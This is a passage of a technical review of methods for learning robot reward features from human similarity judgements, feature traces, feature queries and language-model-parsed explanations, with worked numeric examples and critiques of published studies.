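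A longer code would eventually include the tilt, but every extra number adds a weight that must be learned from preference comparisons. The code might also spread the tilt across several numbers in a complicated way that a linear score could not easily use. Cropping the image around the cup, or giving the cup's pixels more weight in the reconstruction error, may well work, but only because a person has already specified that the cup matters. Later studies, including *SIRL*, therefore compare autoencoders with descriptors trained on human judgements of which behaviours are alike.

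Other training tasks favour different information. For example, a network can learn to predict which action took the agent from one state to the next. A shadow that moves independently of the agent's actions doesn't help with this task, so the network is less likely to encode it. But the network is also less likely to encode anything else that doesn't reveal the action, such as how hot the coffee is. In terms of the information bottleneck, each task replaces the person's judgement Y with a target that is easier to obtain. The resulting descriptor is useful for learning preferences only to the extent that this target and Y depend on the same things.

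### A pretrained descriptor with linear weights

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) describes Bayesian REX, a method that combines several of these tasks, and applies it to Atari games. The method starts with demonstrations and preferences between them. A network first learns to encode the game screen as a vector φ(s). Its training tasks include reconstructing the screen, predicting the next one, identifying the action taken between two screens, and estimating how much time separates them. None of these tasks requires preferences, but the network can also train on preferences at this stage, in which case the descriptor no longer comes from unlabelled data alone.

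The algorithm then freezes φ and learns only the weights w. A demonstration's descriptor is the sum of φ(s) over its screens, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each preference for any w. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a small random change to w. It always accepts a change that makes the preferences more probable, and accepts any other change with a probability that depends on how much less probable the preferences become. After many steps, the accepted weights form a sample from the posterior distribution of w given the preferences.

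Freezing φ makes this fast because the algorithm calculates each demonstration's descriptor only once. Testing a new w then takes a few multiplications and additions. Brown and colleagues report drawing 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning typically had to solve a new planning problem for every proposed reward, which would be impractical for a video game.

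The samples of w can also be used to estimate a policy's value cautiously. The algorithm can calculate the policy's score under every sampled w from its average descriptor. If the score is above 10 for 95% of the samples, for example, 10 is a cautious estimate. A low cautious estimate is a reason to distrust a policy with a high average score. Brown and colleagues used such estimates to compare the risk of different policies and to detect some that exploited errors in the learned reward.

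This check covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the descriptor. If the frozen φ has lost the tilt of the cup, the rewards computed from all 100,000 samples leave out tilt, and they may be similar and high for a motion that spills the coffee. The distribution over w that Sadigh and colleagues use for four designed features has the same limitation, but a person can read the names of those features and notice what is missing.

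## Can judgements of similarity show which features matter to people?

Engineers with aerospace experience wrote the 30 features for the fast jet. Most people who use a robot could not write such a list, and may not know which features they respond to. But they can watch three motions and say which two are most alike.

Suppose three motions carry a cup past an apple. The first two keep the cup level but pass the apple on different sides, while the third follows the same path as the first but tilts the cup. Someone who judges the two level motions most alike has probably noticed the tilt and cares less about the path, although they have mentioned neither. With enough answers like this, an algorithm can look for a descriptor that puts motions close together if people find them alike and far apart if they don't.

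This kind of question is called a similarity query. The answer doesn't show whether tilting the cup is good or bad, so people with opposite preferences can answer the same queries and share the resulting descriptor. Each person then needs to answer preference comparisons only to fit their own reward model. *SIRL* asks people to pick a pair rather than rate how similar two motions are, because people are better at relative judgements.

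### From an answer to a descriptor

Let A and P be the two motions that the person paired, and let N be the odd one out. Let d be the squared distance between two motions' descriptors, so d(A, P) = ‖φ(A) − φ(P)‖². A descriptor that matches the person's judgement has d(A, P) < d(A, N).

An algorithm could penalise only violations of this inequality, but then a useless φ that gave every motion the same descriptor would escape any penalty, since all distances would be zero. The usual solution is to require a gap of at least α, called the margin, so that d(A, P) + α ≤ d(A, N). The triplet loss is the amount by which the descriptor falls short of this:

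L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Identical descriptors now give a loss of α for every answer. A is called the anchor because the loss measures both distances from it. The person chose a pair without naming an anchor, so *SIRL* uses each member of the pair as the anchor in turn and adds L(A, P, N) to L(P, A, N).

In the apple and cup example, each motion has two numbers, side (0 for left, 2 for right) and tilt (0 for level, 1 for tilted). A is (0, 0), P is (2, 0) and N is (0, 1). The descriptor multiplies the side by a and the tilt by b, and both start at 1. With a margin of 1, the first term of the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the second is 4 − 5 + 1 = 0. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a and b in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, here with a step size of 0.05.

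| Step | a (side) | b (tilt) | d(A, P) | d(A, N) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.77 | 0 |

One answer has shrunk the side and stretched the tilt. Real systems do the same, but they train a neural network to minimise the sum of the losses over all the answers.

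The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole descriptor doesn't change it. A learned component may therefore be a mixture of tilt and height, with no obvious name. A linear reward can still work, because its weights can be rotated in the same way. Wang et al. and Ding et al. both found that their learned descriptors were roughly rotated versions of the true ones.

A program can also make triplets without asking anybody. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), which uses the triplet loss to model how people perceive robot swarms, describes the standard method. The program alters a copy of one example and treats the copy as similar to the original, and a different example as dissimilar. But whoever chooses the alterations decides what counts as alike. For example, if the program only shifts and crops images, the descriptor will learn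 to ignore position, even if position matters to the user.

### One descriptor for several people

*SIRL* learns φ from similarity queries, then freezes it and fits a separate reward model to each person's preference comparisons. Andreea Bobu, Yi Liu and their co-authors first tested this with simulated people in a small grid world and on the robot arm whose trajectories each have 2,037 numbers. The simulated people cared about four features. For the arm, these were its distances from the table, the laptop and a person, and the tilt of what it carried. The simulated people answered each similarity query by picking the two trajectories whose features were closest. The learner received only the raw trajectories, not these features, and compressed each trajectory into six numbers.

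The researchers compared this descriptor with one from an autoencoder, several from networks trained on preference comparisons, and one from a network with random weights. With 1,000 similarity queries, *SIRL* predicted 20 new preferences better than all of these in both environments. With only 100 queries on the arm, its predictions were no better than chance.

The random network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Preference comparisons reveal only what matters for the rewards that produced them, so a network can learn quantities that happen to correlate with those rewards. Using more people to avoid this leaves less data from each person, with only 20 comparisons each when 50 simulated people supply 1,000. Similarity answers don't have this problem in the simulation, because everyone uses the same four features and would answer every query identically.

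The study with real people had ten participants aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background. They watched the arm in a version of the task with two features, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the arm to stay high above the table, and made 100 preference comparisons, 70 for training and 30 for testing.

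The descriptor learned from all ten people's similarity answers was about twice as good as the random network at predicting the two true features, and significantly better at predicting preferences. When the researchers left one person's similarity answers out of the training data, the descriptor worked almost as well for that person, which suggests that new users could benefit from earlier users' answers.

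But the improvement in predicting preferences was much smaller than in simulation, and a random network is a weak baseline. The study did not compare *SIRL* with an autoencoder or with hand-coded versions of the two features. A designer could have coded those two distances in a few lines, whereas the ten participants gave 1,000 similarity answers before stating any preferences. Similarity queries would be more valuable where nobody can write the features, but the experiment could not easily have tested this because the researchers needed to know the true features to measure success.

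### A softmax in place of the margin

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method, DivHF, for quality diversity algorithms. They ask people which two of three behaviours are most alike and which two differ most, which puts all three distances in order. Six orders are possible, so an answer carries up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with 1.6 bits for picking only the most similar pair.

If x₁ and x₂ are the most alike and x₁ and x₃ differ most, DivHF assumes that the probability of this judgement is

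P = exp(λ · sim(x₁, x₂)) / (exp(λ · sim(x₁, x₂)) + exp(λ · sim(x₁, x₃)))

Here sim measures the similarity of two descriptors, and λ controls how sharply the probability responds to it. The loss is −log P. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with similarities in place of rewards. (The general form with any number of options is called a softmax.)

For the motions in the table above, with minus the squared distance as the similarity and λ = 1, P is 1 / (1 + e³), or 5%, at step 0, and the softmax loss is 3.05. At step 3, P is 83% and the loss is 0.19. The triplet loss has already reached zero by then, so under it this answer would no longer change the descriptor, while the softmax loss would continue to separate the motions by smaller and smaller amounts.

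Wang and colleagues argue that human judgements are relative, so it is better to optimise a proportion than a difference. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because the proportion depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Optimising the proportion only changes how much influence an answer has once the descriptor mostly agrees with it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment used four simulated robots from a standard set of walking and running tasks. The true descriptor was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. A program that knew these fractions answered 25,000 queries. They trained descriptors on the answers, then used each descriptor in a MAP-Elites search. Accuracy below is how often a descriptor put all three distances in the right order, which random guessing would achieve 17% of the time. The last column gives the total performance across all filled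 cells, relative to that of a search using the true descriptor.

| Robot | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, triplet loss | Accuracy, softmax loss | Search score with softmax, relative to the true descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 48% |

The softmax loss produced more accurate descriptors than the triplet loss for all four robots, though only slightly for the humanoid, and led to a better search for three of them. But a more accurate descriptor did not always improve the search. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF had an accuracy of only 35% but a search score 60% higher than the full version's.

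None of this shows that people can supply such answers, because the program never made a mistake and compared exactly the quantities the researchers wanted to recover. A person watching a walking robot might pay more attention to its speed or whether it looks about to fall, and might find it hard to tell whether a foot was on the ground 40% or 50% of the time. At ten seconds per query, a person would need 69 hours to answer 25,000 queries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries is a limitation, and found that too few could lead to poor performance.

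They also gave the learned descriptor as many numbers as the true one, but nobody knows how many features a real person uses. Doubling the descriptor's length improved accuracy, so guessing too high may be safer than guessing too low. But they warn that a descriptor with too many numbers is hard for people to understand and for the search to explore.

### Updating the descriptor during the search

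Like AURORA, Ding and colleagues' method, QDHF, updates its descriptor as the search finds new behaviour, but it learns from similarity judgements. It collects these at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search. For each judgement, the judge sees a reference solution and two others, all from the current archive, and chooses which of the two is more like the reference. The descriptor is a linear function with two outputs, trained with the triplet loss.

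They first tried to recover known descriptors. The true descriptor was the position of the endpoint for a ten-joint robot arm, and the robot's final position for the maze. Programs with access to these positions supplied 1,000 judgements for the arm and 200 for the maze. The scores below add up the performance of the best solution in each cell, using cells based on the true positions. "Everything found" includes solutions the algorithm discovered but did not keep.

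| | Best version of AURORA | Similarity answers at the start only | QDHF | True descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, everything found | 53.0 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Arm, final archive | 18.3 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, everything found | 40.0 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 22.9 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

Updating the descriptor clearly helped the search, which found almost as much as it did with the true descriptor. The final archives were less good, and in the maze, QDHF's archive was no better than those of the alternatives. An archive keeps only one solution per cell, so if a learned descriptor puts two distant positions in the same cell, the algorithm discards one.

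Both tasks were also easy to learn. The input for the maze already contained the robot's position at every moment. For the arm, Ding and colleagues added up the joint angles along the arm and took sines and cosines of the totals. The endpoint of a flat arm is a weighted sum of these sines and cosines, so a linear function could represent the true descriptor perfectly. Still, on the arm, QDHF beat the other learned descriptors even when 20% of its judgements were wrong and none of theirs were.

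The third task was to generate varied images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written prompts. A pretrained network converted each image into 512 numbers, which QDHF compressed into two. The 10,000 similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 sets of three images that people had labelled. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", one of the two learned numbers roughly followed the size of the bear, and the landscape changed from rocky to green as the other varied.

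Ding and colleagues compared QDHF with generating the same number of images at random and keeping those that best matched the prompt. QDHF's images matched the prompts about equally well and were on average 28% farther apart. The greater distance is weak evidence because DreamSim both supplied the training judgements and measured the distances. The human evaluation is more informative. Crowdworkers compared sets of images for 100 prompts, with 50 evaluations per prompt, without knowing which method had made which set.

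| Question | QDHF | Random images | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |

On a separate set of 100 prompts describing two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, evaluators judged QDHF's images more accurate 53% of the time and the alternative's 41% of the time.

People therefore gave no judgements for the arm or the maze, and only indirect ones for training on images. The evaluation also doesn't show that the two learned numbers can predict anyone's preferences. The crowdworkers preferred a varied set of images, but Ding and colleagues did not use the descriptor to predict which single image a person would like.

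### Learning from what people choose to look at

Answering hundreds of similarity queries is tedious and gives the user nothing immediately useful. Dennler and colleagues' method, contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA), instead uses data that people produce while doing something they want to do.

In the first study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find things in a room. For example, one signal meant that the robot was searching, and another that it had the requested item. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. Participants browsed a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. They could see up to 100 options at a time, and they tried out the promising ones on the robot.

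CLEA divides each set of options into those a person tried and those they ignored. It forms a triplet from two options in one group and one in the other, and applies the same triplet loss as *SIRL*. Participants tried about 73 options each on average, at 9 seconds per option. They could also choose their favourite of three options, but each choice took 27 seconds.

These triplets rest on the crude assumption that sounds a person ignores are alike. Somebody might ignore one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too cheerful, but CLEA would still treat them as similar. The hope is that such mismatches average out across many people and choices. To test whether the resulting descriptors were useful, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people each rank five signals at a time in ten rounds.

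### Four criteria for a good descriptor

Dennler and colleagues judged their descriptors by four criteria, which they call completeness, minimality, simplicity and explainability. The criteria come from the review by Bobu and colleagues, who say that a robot's representation should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, require little human effort and be understandable to people.

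The first three aims correspond to parts of the review's formula for what a robot's representation is missing. Completeness corresponds to the error, and minimality to the penalty for each dimension. Simplicity corresponds to the use of a matrix F, because a linear function usually takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one. The formula only approximates these aims. For example, a descriptor with three numbers gets a small penalty even if all three are irrelevant.

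| Criterion | How Dennler and colleagues tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Accuracy of a neural reward model on new rankings, with 128 numbers in the descriptor | A version of CLEA did best for videos and sounds, and tied with a random network for head movements |
| Simplicity | How well a linear reward model learned a person's weights over 100 comparisons, with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers | Versions of CLEA did best in 13 of 15 cases |
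| Minimality | The same test with only 8 numbers | A version of CLEA did best for all three kinds of signal |
| Explainability | Similarity between a person's favourite signal and the nearest one designed in the first study | A version of CLEA did best for all three kinds of signal |

The alternatives were autoencoders, large pretrained networks for video and sound, and random networks. The table lists "versions of CLEA" because Dennler and colleagues tested CLEA alone and combined with each of two kinds of autoencoder. CLEA alone did best in only one of the 15 simplicity tests, while the combination with a variational autoencoder did best in ten. A designer would therefore need some preference data to choose between the versions.

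The linear models also scored far below the maximum of 1, which would mean that the estimated weights pointed in exactly the right direction throughout. The best scores in the 15 cases ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. Dennler and colleagues assumed that the right direction was given by the descriptor of each person's favourite signal.

Their test of explainability is the least convincing. The idea is to explain an unfamiliar signal by showing a similar one that somebody designed earlier. But the test measures similarity within the learned descriptor, so a descriptor that made all signals nearly identical would score very well. Nobody asked participants whether the familiar signals helped them understand the unfamiliar ones.

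### Alike or equally good?

Similarity queries work for preference learning only if people judge similarity by the same features that determine their preferences. But a person may not care about the most visible difference between two motions. A quality diversity search can often do without the assumption that similarity reflects preference. If the aim is a set of images that look different to people, it makes sense to ask people which images look different.

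The four motions in the information bottleneck example differ in which side of the apple they pass and how far the cup tilts. Suppose a person watching them on a screen groups them by path, because the path is easiest to see. Any three of the motions include exactly one pair on the same side, so a descriptor that records only the side predicts all of this person's similarity answers. But when asked which motion is better, the same person always chooses the level cup, a preference the descriptor cannot represent. Collecting more similarity answers of the same kind or using a longer descriptor would not help, because none of the answers depends on tilt.

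Dennler and colleagues give a real example in which judgements of similarity would depend on how people understand the question. Robot gestures that express fear and excitement can involve very similar joint angles, so people might call them alike if they compare the movements but not if they compare what the gestures express. An autoencoder places these gestures close together because their joint angles are similar, which may be why adding an autoencoder to CLEA sometimes made CLEA perform worse for head movements.

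*SIRL* offers a partial defence of the assumption. People presumably have a general idea of what a robot might do for them, so their similarity judgements could include features that are irrelevant to today's task but important for another. However, some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. For example, motion B might match motion A's height above the table, while motion C matches A's distance from the laptop. People may decide which is more similar to A by the feature they care about more, in which case their answers are not independent of their preferences.

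The paper acknowledges this, and that the experiment made the assumption easier to satisfy. The researchers had described the two features and some possible preferences beforehand, which almost "engineered" what participants would notice. The paper suggests a study with people who already know their robot and receive much less guidance. Dennler and colleagues avoided the problem by giving participants an open-ended design task and never telling them what to prefer. But people try out the signals that interest them, so CLEA's data already partly reflect preference. Dennler and colleagues also expect the method to work less well with people who know the robot and have no reason to explore.

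*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption by defining similarity in terms of preference. In its method, RAPL, a person ranks three videos by how well the robot behaves, and the ranking determines which videos should be close together. The algorithm adjusts the last layer of a pretrained image network, which outputs 32 numbers for each frame. The reward for a new video depends on how closely its frames match those of a good demonstration.

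Tian and colleagues tested this with 150 triplets from a simulated person. In one task, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone, and it succeeded about as often with RAPL's reward as with the true one. In another, the simulated person wanted the robot to push two objects at the same time rather than one by one. RAPL did better on this task than a reward model trained directly on the same 150 triplets, though RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations.

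Defining similarity by one person's preferences makes the descriptor less useful to other people. The laptop owner from the first section has weights of +1 for distance, −0.5 for height and −0.5 for tilt. For that person, a motion with a value of 2 for all three features and a motion with a value of 1 for all three both score 0, so RAPL's training does not require the descriptor to distinguish them. But the spill-averse person, who gives tilt a weight of −2, scores them −3 and −1.5, and would choose the second 82% of the time. If the learned descriptor has merged the two motions, the spill-averse person needs a new descriptor as well as new weights.

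## Can people teach features directly?

Similarity queries show only indirectly which features people notice. If someone already knows that a cup's tilt matters, it may be quicker to let them say so or show the robot what tilt is.

### Moving the arm from more to less

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes feature expansive reward learning (FERL). When a person pushes the robot in a way its features cannot explain, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature instead of ignoring the push.

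The person responds with feature traces. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The algorithm assumes the feature weakens steadily along the way, so every pair of states in the trace has a known order. A trace of 31 states, the average in the reward-learning experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs.

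The algorithm fits a neural network φ to these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. It also trains the network to give every starting state the same high value and every final state the same low value. This lets people show the shape of a feature. For example, someone who minds the arm in front of them more than at their side can make longer traces to the front. Because all the traces must end at the same value, the network learns a zone that extends further forwards. However, the traces do not show how steeply the feature falls between the two ends.

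An expert who knew the algorithm taught six features on a real robot arm. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or distance from a laptop, but a feature that discouraged passing between two objects needed more.

Bobu and colleagues then compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward at once from demonstrations. Both methods were given two features and lacked a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces for FERL and ten demonstrations for the network. Only FERL improved steadily with more data. The demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, so FERL's advantage did not come from having more recorded states.

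Twelve novices, all with a technical background, also taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of a random network. When only one feature was missing, a novice's version of it led to a better reward than learning everything from expert demonstrations. When all the features came from novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. The comparison put FERL at a disadvantage, because the competing network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, but the result also suggests that errors in several taught features can add up.

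FERL did not remove the need for design either. The network learned accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so Bobu and colleagues gave it only one or the other for each feature.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

If the robot already has a list of features, people can simply point to the one that mattered. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each preference comparison with a feature query, which asks which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in score. In symbols, the probability of naming feature i is proportional to

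exp(β · |wᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))|)

where β measures how reliably the person identifies that feature.

In the coffee example, moving from trajectory A to trajectory B changes the laptop owner's score by +2 for distance, −0.5 for height and −0.5 for tilt. For the spill-averse person, the changes are +2, −0.5 and −2. With β = 1, the laptop owner would name tilt 15% of the time and the spill-averse person 45%. If the robot's user is equally likely to be either person, picks A and names tilt, the probability that they are the spill-averse person is 87%, compared with 70% based on the choice of A alone.

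Basu and colleagues tested this with simulated drivers and then with ten students, using seven driving features. Each student answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with the additional feature query. In ten new driving situations, the students chose the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. But each comparison with a feature query gave two answers instead of one, so the study does not show whether naming features is a better use of time than making more comparisons.

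Feature queries may also make people's comparisons more reliable. Estimates from a small pilot imply that, when two trajectories' scores differ by 0.5, people would choose the better one 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% without them. Basu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because their algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features and were therefore easier to judge.

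### Treating silence as evidence

If someone explains their choice by mentioning only tilt, a listener might conclude that they don't care about height. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds this inference into reward learning. People say which of two options is better overall, which is better on individual features, and which features were important. The method then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and assumes that the person's choice would stay the same. If there are six features and the person mentions only one, a single answer can produce 31 additional comparisons.

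Some of these invented comparisons may be wrong. Suppose one motion beats another by 1 point on distance and 0.6 points each on height and tilt, and the person mentions only distance because it contributed most. Swapping the two motions' height and tilt values turns the first motion's 2.2-point lead into a 0.2-point deficit, but the algorithm still records a preference for it.

In simulations of people choosing mushrooms to pick, the method learned faster than one using ordinary comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, gave them reward functions to apply and asked each of them 30 queries. Twelve answered only ordinary comparisons, 12 also compared individual features, and 12 compared features and described what mattered. The descriptions again helped the learner, but participants followed rules the researchers supplied,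 so the study does not show how well people can describe their own preferences.

People who compared individual features took significantly longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than the group that answered only ordinary comparisons. The group that also wrote descriptions showed neither difference, which is puzzling because the paper describes their task as the feature-comparison task with more work added. With 12 people per group, this is weak evidence that writing descriptions takes little effort.

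### Asking for more or less of a quality

Many people could not define a humanlike walk but could ask a household robot to step more softly at night. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) presents two methods that let people make such requests. An algorithm first learns to measure qualities such as softness and step size from clips that somebody has ranked by each quality. One of the methods then trains a reward function that takes a target strength for each quality as an input. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of a quality, and the algorithm adjusts the target.

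Because the user adjusts a target instead of a weight, they can settle on a moderate value, which a linear score could not express.

Guan and colleagues report that about 200 labelled clips were enough to learn the qualities, and that a user then needed to give feedback only about ten times, whereas learning from preference comparisons took hundreds of answers per task. The labelling is additional work, which they expect the robot's builders to do, but the same labels can serve many users.

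### One feature in different contexts

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use a different kind of question to teach calibrated features, which adjust an ordinary feature to its context. In a contextual feature query, a person sees two states and judges in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. If the feature is distance to a laptop, they might choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug held dangerously close. If it is distance to a stove, they might call two states equal because the stove is off in both.

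These answers separate how much the person cares about protecting the laptop from how the fullness of the mug changes the importance of distance. An ordinary comparison mixes the two. A calibrated feature can be reused when the person's priorities change. Answers of "equal" are especially useful because they show where a difference in distance should have no effect, and training gives them ten times the weight of other answers.

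With simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. That count excludes the 100 or 300 queries used beforehand to learn the features, although the alternatives received the same number of training queries. In the tests with 100 queries, only one feature depended on context, and the method spent all its queries on that feature, which assumes that the user can tell the robot which feature it is. When all three features depended on context and shared 300 queries, the advantage was smaller.

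The 12 people in the user study answered 50 practice queries and then 100 for each of two features, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. Their ratings of the learned features levelled off between 50 and 100 queries, so 50 per feature may be enough. But we estimated that roughly 50 noisy comparisons would teach the weights of all three features in the coffee example, so teaching context is easiest to justify when the feature will be used for many tasks.

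In simulations where stove heat and cup fullness varied continuously, the learned features sometimes still depended on distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty. These cases had motivated the method, but the randomly chosen queries included too few of them. The problem did not appear in the user study, which used a few separate levels of heat and sharpness.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

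A person demonstrating how to carry coffee may concentrate on the laptop and forget to keep the robot arm away from people. A learner that treats the demonstration as equally informative about every feature can then become confident in a false conclusion about the person's preferences. Merker and colleagues therefore direct most of their preference comparisons at the neglected features. The invented estimates below show why this helps.

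| Feature | Weight estimated from demonstrations | Estimate before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop (taught well) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to a person (neglected) | −0.3 ± 0.1 | No estimate |
| Distance to the apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | Close to 0 |

If the true weight on distance to a person is +0.5, the standard method starts by assigning a fairly high probability to the arm needing to stay close to people, and must use its first few questions to correct this. The new method starts by favouring neither closeness nor distance. Because that weight is now the most uncertain, the usual rule for choosing informative questions selects pairs of motions that differ in their distance to a person.

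The earlier figure of 30.8% was the largest improvement. It came after four questions in one simulated scene, where the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the improvement averaged 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. These figures are improvements in the true reward of the motions that the learned model ranked highest. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant features improved on the standard method by less, so much of the gain seems to come from discarding the misleading estimates.

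The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that when they answer. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who each answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks under each of four versions of the method. Explanations and better starting estimates each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported.

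Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, though. One was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. The simulations suggest that focusing too much on the highlighted feature is a real problem. When a person considers only the distance to people, their answers show whether they want more of it, but not how much laptop clearance they would give up to get it. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

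In the study with people, the researchers also told participants the four objectives and gave the algorithm the correct list of features that earlier teaching had neglected. In the simulations, the method had to identify the neglected features from demonstrations. When it misidentified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and started from a worse position.

Merker and colleagues compared their participants' effort with that of 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. The average score for physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was also lower for answering questions, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but that difference was not statistically significant.

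### Attaching reasons to preferences

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated robot driving past obstacles to a goal. For each choice, the person also selected one or more reasons from a list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.

A neural network turned measurements of each moment into a hidden vector, from which it had to predict both the person's choice and their reasons. The reasons help to shape the descriptor itself, whereas feature queries use reasons to estimate the weights on fixed features. Nayak and colleagues then trained robots on a combination of the learned reward and an ordinary reward for reaching the goal safely.

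They also tried penalizing large rewards and sudden changes in reward, which requires no additional human input. In the results below, "weight" means the weight given to the learned reward. Three annotators judged the motions without knowing which method had produced them.

| Training data and method | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
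|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Preferences, reasons and penalty | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Reasons helped a lot when there was no penalty. With the penalty, adding reasons made little difference to the annotators' judgements and had mixed effects on success. Part of the benefit of reasons may therefore have come from more stable training rather than from their content. Training on randomly shuffled reasons would help separate these explanations.

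### What people cannot name or show

One objection to all these methods is that people don't know everything they care about. The user studies provide little evidence on this, because the researchers usually chose the features. Bobu and colleagues described each feature to novices before asking them to teach it. Basu and colleagues gave participants a list of seven features, and Nayak and colleagues gave them a list of reasons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues came closer to testing people's own views by letting participants decide how heat and sharpness should matter, but the researchers still chose the two distances.

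Some preferences may be impossible to teach this way. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to demonstrate a feature as abstract as comfort. Peng and colleagues describe someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. Asking this person to list features would not reveal the preference, but ordinary comparisons would.

The objection has less force when teaching happens in response to a mistake. A person who has just pushed a robot's arm away from their face only needs to know why they pushed it, and doesn't have to list everything they care about. But the robot must first recognise that its features don't explain the push, and, as we have seen, it may fail to do so when the missing feature correlates with a known one.

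Forgetting to mention a feature also does more damage under some methods than others. After a feature query, an unmentioned feature stays in the descriptor with an uncertain weight, so later comparisons can still show that it matters. Peng and colleagues' method creates comparisons that push the feature's weight towards zero. They limit the risk by swapping only the values that appeared in the original pair, instead of assuming that the feature never matters. Asking the person to confirm that each unmentioned feature is irrelevant would be safer still, but with a long list of features this would undo much of the saving in effort.

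## Can language models propose descriptors for robots and simulated agents?

People have to think in terms of a robot's features to teach it a new one by moving its arm, or to choose one from a list. Most would rather say "you nearly hit the laptop". A large language model can match such a remark to quantities the robot measures, suggest a reason the person didn't give, or write new features as code.

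### From a remark to a moment

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people explain each preference comparison in a sentence. The researchers list the features beforehand, and OpenAI's GPT-4 matches the sentence to the list. For each feature mentioned, GPT-4 outputs whether the person was pleased and whether the feature's value was high or low.

Suppose the laptop owner from the first section picks trajectory B and types: "It kept well away from my laptop, but the cup tipped too much." For our three features, GPT-4 should return two results:

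- Distance to the laptop: positive, high
- Tilt of the cup: negative, high

A program then measures these two features at every moment of B. For each feature, it finds the fixed-length stretch where the value is highest, which Holk and colleagues call a highlight. If GPT-4 had returned "low", the program would look for the lowest values. The measurements below are invented, but their averages match the earlier ones for B. Each highlight lasts three moments.

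| Moment | Distance (cm) | Tilt (degrees) | Push on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 10 | +0.81 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | +0.90 |
| 5 | 38 | 15 | +1 − 0.81 = +0.19 |
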